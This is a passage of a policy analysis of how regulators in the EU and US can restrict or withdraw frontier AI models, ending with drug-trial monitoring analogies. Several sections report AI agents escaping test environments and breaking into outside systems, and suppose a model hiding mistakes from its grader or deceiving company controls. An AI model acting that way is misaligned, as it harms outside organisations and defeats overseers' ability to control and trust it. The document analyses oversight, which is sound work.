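The European Union's 2024 AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, legal authority to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose AI model against its developer's wishes. The EU can also impose fines, whereas a developer that broke a private agreement to slow down would face none. The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, so it covers developers that would never join an American accord.

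There is no public sign that the Commission has used this power against a frontier developer. In autumn 2026 it began questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, and this could become the first case.

### What became enforceable in August 2026

The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm from these models, including harm from chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of human control. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

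These duties began on 2 August 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* explains that the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines until a year later. For models already on the market before August 2025, full enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. That exception matters little for frontier developers because they replace their models every few months.

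The Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The office also runs a confidential channel where people who work with developers can report violations, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026).

### From an alert to a withdrawal

Suppose a company launches a model in Europe that can give a novice usable instructions for growing a dangerous virus. The company considers its filters good enough, but outside researchers get past them.

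The case could start with the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. They can send a "qualified alert" under Article 90 (European Commission's edition of the Act) if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level. A simple majority of the panel must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so an alert needs 31 votes if all the seats are full. The Commission may then investigate but does not have to, and it can also open a case without an alert.

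The AI Office would probably ask first for the company's test results and its reasons for trusting the filters. Article 91 entitles the Commission to the documents the Act requires developers to keep and to anything else it needs to judge whether they have complied. If the answers are inadequate, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk directly, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself or have outside experts test it.

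Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, its testers can demand as much access as a developer's own employees have, including access to the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour). They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what they were testing. METR's staff have broad access at Anthropic because the company invited them, whereas the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access.

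If the tests confirm the danger, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the company to reduce the risk, for example with better filters. The Commission can also ask the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it from customers.

| Step | Legal basis | What must be true | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel | Article 90 | The panel has reason to suspect a concrete risk at Union level | The Commission may ignore it |
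| Request for documents | Article 91 | The Commission needs them to judge compliance | It must give its purpose and a deadline |
| Evaluation of the model | Article 92 | The documents are insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | The AI Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives |
| Risk-reducing measures | Article 93 | The evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" | A full evaluation has to come first |
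| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Article 93 | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | The Act gives no threshold of danger |
| Urgent interim measure | Article 5 of the procedural rules | There is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act | A dangerous model is not enough without an apparent breach |

Article 93 expressly requires an evaluation before the Commission demands better filters but not before it demands a withdrawal, even though withdrawal is the harsher measure. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a withdrawal.

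The company could also avoid a formal demand by offering to fix the problem, and the Commission could make that offer legally binding. The Commission could then hold the company to its promise even after keeping it became expensive, which no second party could do with Anthropic's pledge to pause.

This process could take months, during which the virus instructions would remain available. The procedural rules therefore let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. This is the closest thing in European law to an emergency stop for a frontier model, but it may be open to challenge. Articles 90 to 93 do not mention interim measures, so a company could argue that the Commission had granted itself a power that legislators had not given it. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows restrictions and the new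 rules only let it act quickly.

### What it costs to refuse

Although Article 93 uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a company under Article 101 if it intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

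The fine is capped at three per cent of the previous year's turnover, or about eleven days' revenue. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025, so a fine imposed in 2026 could not exceed about $390 million. Anthropic's revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion if its last quarter matches its third, and the limit for a fine in 2027 would then be about $1.5 billion. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns that in a little over eight days.

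Obeying a withdrawal order could cost more than the fine for ignoring it. If Europe provided a fifth of Anthropic's revenue and a withdrawal stopped all of it, the company would lose about $37 million a day, and its losses would exceed the maximum fine in about six weeks. The actual loss would be smaller, because many customers would accept an older model. But a company that considered only money might still prefer a fine to a long withdrawal.

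A company that defied the Commission would also risk a further case if it kept selling the model, and European businesses might hesitate to rely on a supplier in open conflict with the regulator. A penalty for each day of refusal would be a stronger deterrent. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules for setting amounts, but the sentence that empowers the Commission mentions only fines.

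### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act leaves developers to work out how to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in 2025, fills in much of the detail. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), they have committed to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

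The Code also contains something close to a pledge to pause. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes provisions under which signatories continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Anthropic has dropped its own general pledge to pause, but the Code's commitment still applies to it as a signatory.

A familiar weakness is that the company both sets the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether it has met them. However, the AI Office can demand to see the company's reasoning, and the Commission must consider the company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

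### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, both companies disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and entered the systems of outside organisations. By late September, the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers, asking how they secured their models, gave outside testers access and monitored models after release.

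The AI Office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews article, says the office had found the documents volunteered by the companies insufficient. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had entered any organisation based in the EU.

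On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Reuters relayed the report. The investigations could begin in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

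According to the public record, the Commission has used Article 91 but no stronger power. Formal proceedings could lead to a fine but would not by themselves stop a model. The Commission could ask for restrictions under Article 93 at the same time.

The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI also did not file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. A missing report is easier to prove than a bad risk assessment, but in both cases OpenAI could argue that the Act does not cover research.

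### The research exemption

The Act has two research exclusions, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces. One covers models that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. A recital, an explanatory passage that precedes the articles, extends the second exclusion to research aimed at a product.

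OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore argue that a hacking test on an unreleased model is the kind of work that legislators left unregulated. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market. Gori said that applying it to unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions". *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that lawyers were disputing whether the Act covered the incidents.

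The Commission says that duties on systemic risk apply throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Bloomberg's sources suggested that, under these duties, the incidents in the two cases could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, a company that sells a model in Europe must also be able to show that it developed the model safely.

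That argument is strong for a model that the company later sells, because otherwise a developer could ignore every risk until launch, but it is weaker for a model that never reaches the market. If one of the models involved was already on sale in Europe, the tests did not take place before that model's release, so the second exclusion would not cover them.

The second exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data about a system's intended use. Another possible reply is that the agents' break-in counts as such testing because it reached real systems, but an accidental break-in does not fit the definition well.

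OpenAI could add that its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before the Commission had the power to fine anyone. However, OpenAI's duties under the Act had already applied for almost a year.

### Models that never leave the company

Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. Unlike California's law on frontier models, the European Act does not expressly cover internal use, and Pistillo sets out the arguments for and against interpreting the Act to cover it.

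The argument that the Act covers internal use starts with its rules on AI systems, meaning complete tools built around a model. The Act applies to a developer that supplies a system for its "own use in the Union", to anyone in the EU who uses a system at work, and to a foreign developer whose system produces results for use in the EU. The Act could therefore apply if Anthropic's engineers in a European office used an unreleased coding agent, or received research that the agent had done in San Francisco.

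The duties on systemic risk apply to models and begin only when a developer places a model on the market. But Pistillo argues that companies almost always build a model into a system before using it seriously. Under one of the Act's recitals, a model counts as on the market once its developer puts a system containing it into service.

The same recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97*, exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the Union.

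Under that test, a model that writes the code for a product on sale in Europe would probably be covered. An agent that broke into a European company might also be covered, but only after the harm had happened. A model that only designed its own successor would be the hardest case, because the successor would eventually be a product but was not yet on sale.

The exclusion for scientific research would probably not protect such a model. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) interprets that exclusion as covering only work that is not aimed at developing a product. But it concludes that the Act does not apply to a model in training until the company starts to use it. The Commission's claim that duties begin with pre-training is compatible with this only if the duties apply retroactively once the Act covers the model. The AI Office might then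 have to wait until training was over to ask what went wrong during it.

Even if the Commission won these arguments, its remedy would still be one designed for products. Withdrawal would work well against a model that left security holes in customers' code, because European customers could no longer use the model. It would work less well against the virus instructions, since someone outside Europe could still obtain them and the virus could spread to Europe. If a model learned halfway through training to hide its mistakes, the Commission could not withdraw it, because it would not yet be on the market.

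Risk-reducing measures are more promising for internal models. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could require limits on internet access until a company had dealt with its safety problems. Such a measure would have applied to the summer's incidents. A company would have reason to obey it even if the model never left the United States, because the maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover. Pandit also warned that a company facing a withdrawal can say it has fixed the fault or moved to a different model.

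### Pressure on the Commission

The Commission earns nothing from a model's sales, but it has other reasons to hesitate, including a shortage of expertise. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but told Soares that the Commission must give it political backing, resources and technical expertise.

Outside experts could help, but the best qualified may be hard to appoint. The Commission's rules require it to consider, when judging an expert's independence, any contract the expert has had with any developer over at least the previous twelve months. METR and Apollo have gained knowledge through their access to frontier developers, but their agreements with those developers count against them. The rule protects the Commission from biased advice but reduces an already small pool of qualified experts.

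The AI Office also depends on developers to tell it when something has gone wrong. It can demand weights and source code, but only once it knows which model to ask about, and OpenAI's missing report shows how it can miss an incident. The whistleblower channel may help, but employees who use it would risk their careers and often the value of their shares in the company they report.

Europe's wish to catch up in AI also gives the Commission a reason not to withdraw a model. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, growing companies face administrative burdens and need more proportionate rules. The amendments are evidence of concern about competitiveness, but not of a retreat on dangerous models, because they left intact the Commission's power under Article 93 to restrict or withdraw a model. But withdrawing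 a leading American model would deprive European companies of a tool that their competitors elsewhere could still use, and the European companies would complain to the Commission.

Industry has also lobbied over the procedure. In April 2026 the technology trade association CCIA Europe (2026) told the Commission that its draft rules would benefit from significant improvements. In July the Commission still adopted rules that give it strong powers, including employee-level access and urgent interim measures.

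Pressure from the United States may be harder to resist, because all the frontier developers that the Commission is known to be questioning about the incidents are American. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. Days later, the EU's trade commissioner reportedly held up a competition fine against Google. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine that same week, which suggests that trade pressure can delay a decision without preventing it. A delay of a few days did little harm in an advertising case but could matter a great deal if a dangerous model were already on sale.

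### The five questions applied to the Commission's power

Commission officials who restrict or withdraw a model risk a trade dispute, complaints from European businesses and an embarrassing defeat in court, but they do not lose sales or shareholdings. The Commission could therefore act when a company's executives, directors and staff all had financial reasons not to. A model's commercial value still affects the Commission's risks, because the more valuable the model is, the more European customers will depend on it and the harder the US government is likely to defend it.

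No developer can dismiss or overrule the officials. The EU's courts can reverse their decisions, and legislators can change the Act, as they did in 2026. Decisions this important also involve commissioners responsible for other areas, such as trade and industry, who may want to wait.

The Commission has stronger formal rights to information than OpenAI's committee, Anthropic's trustees or METR, since it can demand everything an employee can see, and the developer has no veto. There is no public evidence that it has used these rights yet. Until it does, it will judge developers largely by their own documents.

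The Commission is never obliged to act, whatever a model's test results. The law uses "may" for every step, so the Commission could lawfully do nothing even if 60 experts unanimously warned that a model was dangerous. Once it does ask for a withdrawal, the company must comply or risk a fine.

The AI Act reduces pressure from rivals by imposing the same duties on every company that sells in Europe. But a withdrawal applies to one company's model, and competitors could immediately take that company's European customers. Outside Europe, the company could keep selling the withdrawn model and training the next one, and its competitors could keep selling and training theirs.

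## United States law and the enforcement of a company's own safety plan

California and New York require the largest AI developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. The European Commission can withdraw a dangerous model, but officials in these states cannot. There is no equivalent federal law, but in 2026 federal agencies used older powers over exports, military purchasing and consumer protection against AI companies. In June, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models within hours.

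### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk, and put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

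Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer must explain how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The law sets no minimum for any of these, so a developer with high thresholds and weak safeguards can comply.

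The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It may remove trade secrets from what it publishes, but must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years.

Developers must report critical safety incidents, but the category is narrower than its name suggests. If a model learned during training to hide its mistakes from the software that grades it, the developer would have to report this only if the model had used deception to get round the company's controls outside a test, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 might not qualify either. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion,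 so that would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or their managers about a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with directors every quarter, so the board gets some information that management did not select. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

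| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
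| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle these risks | None in the Act |
| Express power to block or withdraw a model | None | None |

New York's version bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the new office's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

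### The deployment ban that New York dropped

The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went much further. It prohibited large developers from releasing a model if the release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. If a company had tried to launch a model that could give a novice usable instructions for growing a dangerous virus, a judge could have ordered it to stop.

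Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 repealed the original article before it took effect and replaced it with one modelled on California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that several original provisions survived. The final text from the New York State Senate drops the deployment ban and does not mention injunctions.

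Hochul had a point, because a developer could not have known which risks a judge would call unreasonable. But courts apply that kind of standard in ordinary negligence cases, and the legislature could have made it more specific by tying the ban to named abilities and tests.

California's attorney general might still be able to get a court order. The state's Unfair Competition Law lets judges stop unlawful business practices, and SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law. The attorney general could argue that selling a model in breach of the company's own framework is an unlawful practice. The company would probably reply that the legislature chose a fine as the remedy. There is no public sign that anyone has tried this argument against a frontier developer.

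### Breaking the plan and rewriting it

Suppose a company promises in its framework to hold back any model that could help a novice grow a dangerous virus until outside testers have failed to get past its filters. It then launches such a model while the testers are still succeeding. A court can fine the company up to $1 million for breaking its framework. If the company also writes in its launch report that the filters passed, that is a misleading statement and could cost it another $1 million. At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, $2 million is about 16 minutes of sales. SB 53 doesn't specify whether each day of a breach is a separate violation, but even a hundred maximum fines would take only a little over half a day's revenue, and the model can stay on sale throughout.

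Suppose a second company has the same framework and test results, but on 28 February it changes the framework to allow a launch once the chief executive considers the filters reasonable. It launches the model the next day and has 30 days to publish the new framework with a justification. California's attorney general might argue that the old framework still applied until the new one was public, or that leaving the old one on the website misled people. The company can avoid both arguments by publishing the change on the morning of the launch. It must still summarise its risk assessments, so the public may learn that the filters were weak.

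SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause. The law did not prevent that change, or stop OpenAI from writing a compliance document that omitted its duty to stop developing a Critical model. A developer's safest legal course is to promise little, since each specific promise creates another way to break the law. After the November 2026 elections, WilmerHale, the law firm that had investigated Altman's dismissal, advised companies in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to think carefully before making voluntary commitments.

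Making the plan enforceable helps when a company wants to ignore it quietly. A safety officer can tell the chief executive that launching would be illegal, which is a stronger argument than saying it would be embarrassing, and a colleague who reports the breach has legal protection. A company that instead rewrites its plan openly has to give reasons that employees, journalists and investors can examine.

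### Whether Congress will override the states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts, or overrides, it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered his advisers to work with Congress on a uniform national framework that would pre-empt such state laws (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The order could not repeal state laws by itself. The Justice Department has also intervened in xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026).

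In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte and the Republican Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set uniform national standards for incident reports, risk assessments and independent audits. Neither state requires such audits, so a federal law could strengthen outside scrutiny even while replacing the states' rules.

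Whether federal law would pre-empt state AI laws was still unsettled in late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC had contested every federal move towards pre-emption since the previous December. Until Congress acts, developers have to treat the state laws as binding, though they have less reason to invest in complying with rules that may soon be overridden.

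### The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

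The department did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security thought the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had regularly used such letters to restrict chip sales to China. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given no specific national security rationale.

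Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was valid. Rozenshtein considered the authority plausible and suggested that a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to make a restricted item. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review objected that Lutnick had restricted the models themselves, without naming any such item. Its author also pointed out that Commerce had previously said the mere possibility of access to technology was not an export.

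About two weeks later, Commerce exempted a list of organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, Tech Policy Press reported. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on both models on 30 June, after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). If the two models would have brought in a tenth of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, losing them for 18 days cost the company about $230 million, or 230 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

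The Commerce Department therefore has something close to a working stop power. It acted faster than the European Commission is likely to, and it restricted internal use by barring foreign employees. But the restriction depended on a user's nationality rather than on what the model might do. If Anthropic had found a way to check citizenship, an American criminal could lawfully have kept using Mythos, while a British engineer repairing the flaws Mythos found could not.

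The order also contradicted the administration's stated policy. Ten days earlier, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that expressly rejected mandatory licensing. A developer could not have predicted the letter from even a careful reading of that executive order.

### The Pentagon and the Federal Trade Commission

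The Pentagon had already penalised Anthropic for refusing to allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It ended an agreement with the company and in March 2026 declared it a supply-chain risk, according to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*. Anthropic sued to overturn the designation. A developer can lose customers while such a case is pending, even if it eventually wins.

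The dispute over Anthropic's refusal shows that the government can be a source of commercial pressure, since it buys AI as well as regulating it, although the refusal was not a correction decision. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a military contract required a model without the safeguards in a developer's framework, California could not use the framework to require them.

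The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that advertises a safety plan it doesn't follow may be breaking federal law as well as California's. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

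The agency has also forced companies to destroy models. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models built from users' photos. The complaint concerned how Everalbum had treated its customers' data. The FTC would need a new argument to have a model withdrawn because the model could help someone make a weapon, particularly if the people in danger had never bought anything from the developer.

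### When government action supports a correction decision

A safety team can argue for delaying a launch more easily when the government has defined in advance what counts as a dangerous model and applies the same rule to rivals, because the team can then present the delay as something the law requires of everyone. The state laws partly do this. They require every large developer to follow its published safety plan, but each developer writes its own plan.

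The Commerce order gave such a team much less help. No developer could have avoided it by meeting a known safety standard, and Anthropic's competitors kept selling their models. Newstex notes that some observers attribute the order to the government's quarrel with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, wondered whether the White House was waging "lawfare" against the company. The motive remains unproven, and officials may have had a real security concern they could not publish. Other developers could still reasonably conclude that staying on good terms with the administration matters at least as much as testing models well.

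Investigations can also discourage openness. After Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their summer incidents, regulators asked both for documents. Regulators should do this after a serious failure. But a company that expects the same treatment may look less hard for the next incident, unless the penalty for hiding one is clearly worse than the trouble of reporting it, which a $1 million fine is not.

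### Proposals for a real stop power

On 23 July 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced a "kill switch" bill that would give officials explicit authority to stop a model.

 

According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm. The bill's sponsors cited the attack. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the government could also restrict a risky model without shutting it down.

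Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

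The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published a more detailed plan, *How to pace the US frontier*, soon after the July letter from AI employees. The plan sets out four options for federal rules, which outside auditors with extensive access to the companies would help enforce.

| Option | Example of the rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing to serve customers with existing models | They can still prepare training data and improve efficiency for later |
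| Minimum shares of computing | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Much of the extra time comes before models reach the most dangerous levels |
| Older models for research | AI may assist AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Limit on risk | Each company may create at most a 1% existential risk per month | Companies and governments can put pressure on the assessors |

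The first two options deal directly with the cost of stopping. A company could keep selling its existing models and paying its cloud bills while it slowed or stopped work on new ones, and its American rivals would have to slow or stop too. Publication is meant to deter a company from using the safety share to build better models, because the company would be giving the results to its competitors.

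These rules would do little about a dangerous model already on sale. If a company's product gave out instructions for making a virus, a requirement to use 70% of its computing power to serve customers would not force it to withdraw the product. Officials would still need a separate power over releases.

The limit on risk fits correction decisions better, because a company could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing a misaligned model. But the example figure is very high. If three companies each created a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42% (1 − 0.99^54). The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about the risk and offers its numbers only as an example. In that example, assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if companies go at full speed, and around 40% if the limit applies and the United States stays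 ahead of China. The project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted.

### The case against a stop power

One objection is that legislators cannot define well what they want to ban. In November 2026 the libertarian magazine *Reason* argued that the Sanders and Casar bill would criminalise AI already in use. The bill's list of precursor traits makes this a serious concern, because a trait that seems a sign of superintelligence when legislators write the bill may be an ordinary product feature a year later. Officials would then have to shut down useful systems or choose which violations to ignore.

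That choice would make political misuse easier. A government that can lawfully close any leading developer can threaten the one it dislikes, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 makes this a practical concern. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the danger and considers limits on computing safer than judgements about risk, because the same percentages apply to every company and auditors can check them. An official could still ignore a favoured company's violations, but others could detect that more easily.

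EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's response to the Commerce order, which held that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law along those lines could require officials to name the danger, show their evidence to a judge within days and apply the same test to every developer. This would be slower than Lutnick's letter, but a short emergency order that expired unless a judge approved it could block a deployment in the meantime.

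Without a dedicated stop power, the government can still stop models, as the events of June showed, but officials have to use laws written for other purposes, with fewer limits designed for AI. The overbreadth objection is a good reason to reject a sweeping ban, but it is much weaker against a narrow power over specific, testable dangers.

### The five questions applied to American law

State attorneys general do not lose shares or sales by suing a developer. But California has a stake in the industry's success, because it taxes the income and capital gains of employees whose wealth is in AI shares. Federal officials have to consider the president's wishes and the military's demand for AI.

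No developer can dismiss these officials, but Congress can override the state laws and courts can reverse federal orders. The president can also remove a commerce secretary who refuses to restrict a model, or who restricts one that the president wants on sale.

California gets its information mainly from the companies' own summaries and incident reports, and SB 53 gives state officials no right to test a model. Whistleblowers can provide some of the missing information. The FTC can find out more because it can subpoena internal documents and question executives under oath.

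A company must follow its own safety framework, so if the framework requires a halt, the company is legally required to halt. This is the closest American law comes to a trigger, but the company writes the condition for halting and can change it before a launch. Officials have no duty to act if the company breaches the framework.

All large developers face the same state laws, but the one with the strictest safety plan takes on the most legal risk and may lose customers to rivals that promised less. Federal minimum standards could remove that disadvantage within the United States. The Commerce order instead put one company at a disadvantage by taking away two of its models while leaving its competitors free to sell theirs.

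## Who can stop a drug trial or ground an aircraft

Unlike AI, medicine and aviation have for decades had their own arrangements for stopping drug trials and grounding aircraft. These worked well in December 2006, when the drug company Pfizer gave up its most promising medicine within a day of learning that patients taking it were dying at a higher rate. They failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing employees acting for the regulator had known of problems with the software involved but had not told the regulator.

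### How a data monitoring committee works

In a large drug trial, patients randomly receive either the new drug or a comparison treatment, and neither they nor their doctors know which. The doctors therefore can't see whether one group is dying faster, but a data monitoring committee can. Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes the committee as a small group of experts who regularly review the results and advise the sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial, whether to continue, modify or stop it. US regulations require a committee only for some emergency research on patients who cannot consent, but sponsors of large trials commonly appoint one anyway.

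*Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (Ellenberg, 2012) describes how the committees became independent. In early trials, the investigators or the sponsor often monitored the results. Companies now normally keep their employees out of the sessions where the committee compares the two groups. Most also use two statisticians, one to help run the trial and another to prepare the secret results for the committee.

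The secrecy protects the science as well as the patients. Suppose a company testing a heart failure drug wants to change the trial's main measure to survival. If its statistician already knows that patients on the drug are living longer, regulators won't trust the change. Sponsors need regulators to believe the result, so they have their own reason not to look at the data.

Committees also agree in advance how much evidence should stop a trial, because frequent checking produces false alarms. Suppose a drug has no effect, and a committee stops the trial at the first difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. It will wrongly stop 5% of such trials if it reviews the data once, and about 19% if it reviews the data ten times at even intervals. The O'Brien-Fleming method corrects for this by requiring very strong evidence early. At the first of five reviews, the difference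 must be so large that chance would produce it only about five times in a million.

Rules about harm can be simpler. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, the protocol for a bowel cancer trial, schedules a review after the first 80 patients. The trial is to stop if fewer than half of the patients in the experimental group complete the planned surgery, or if their rate of major complications is at least 20% higher than the other group's. The steering committee makes the final decision but must tell an ethics committee if it rejects the monitors' advice.

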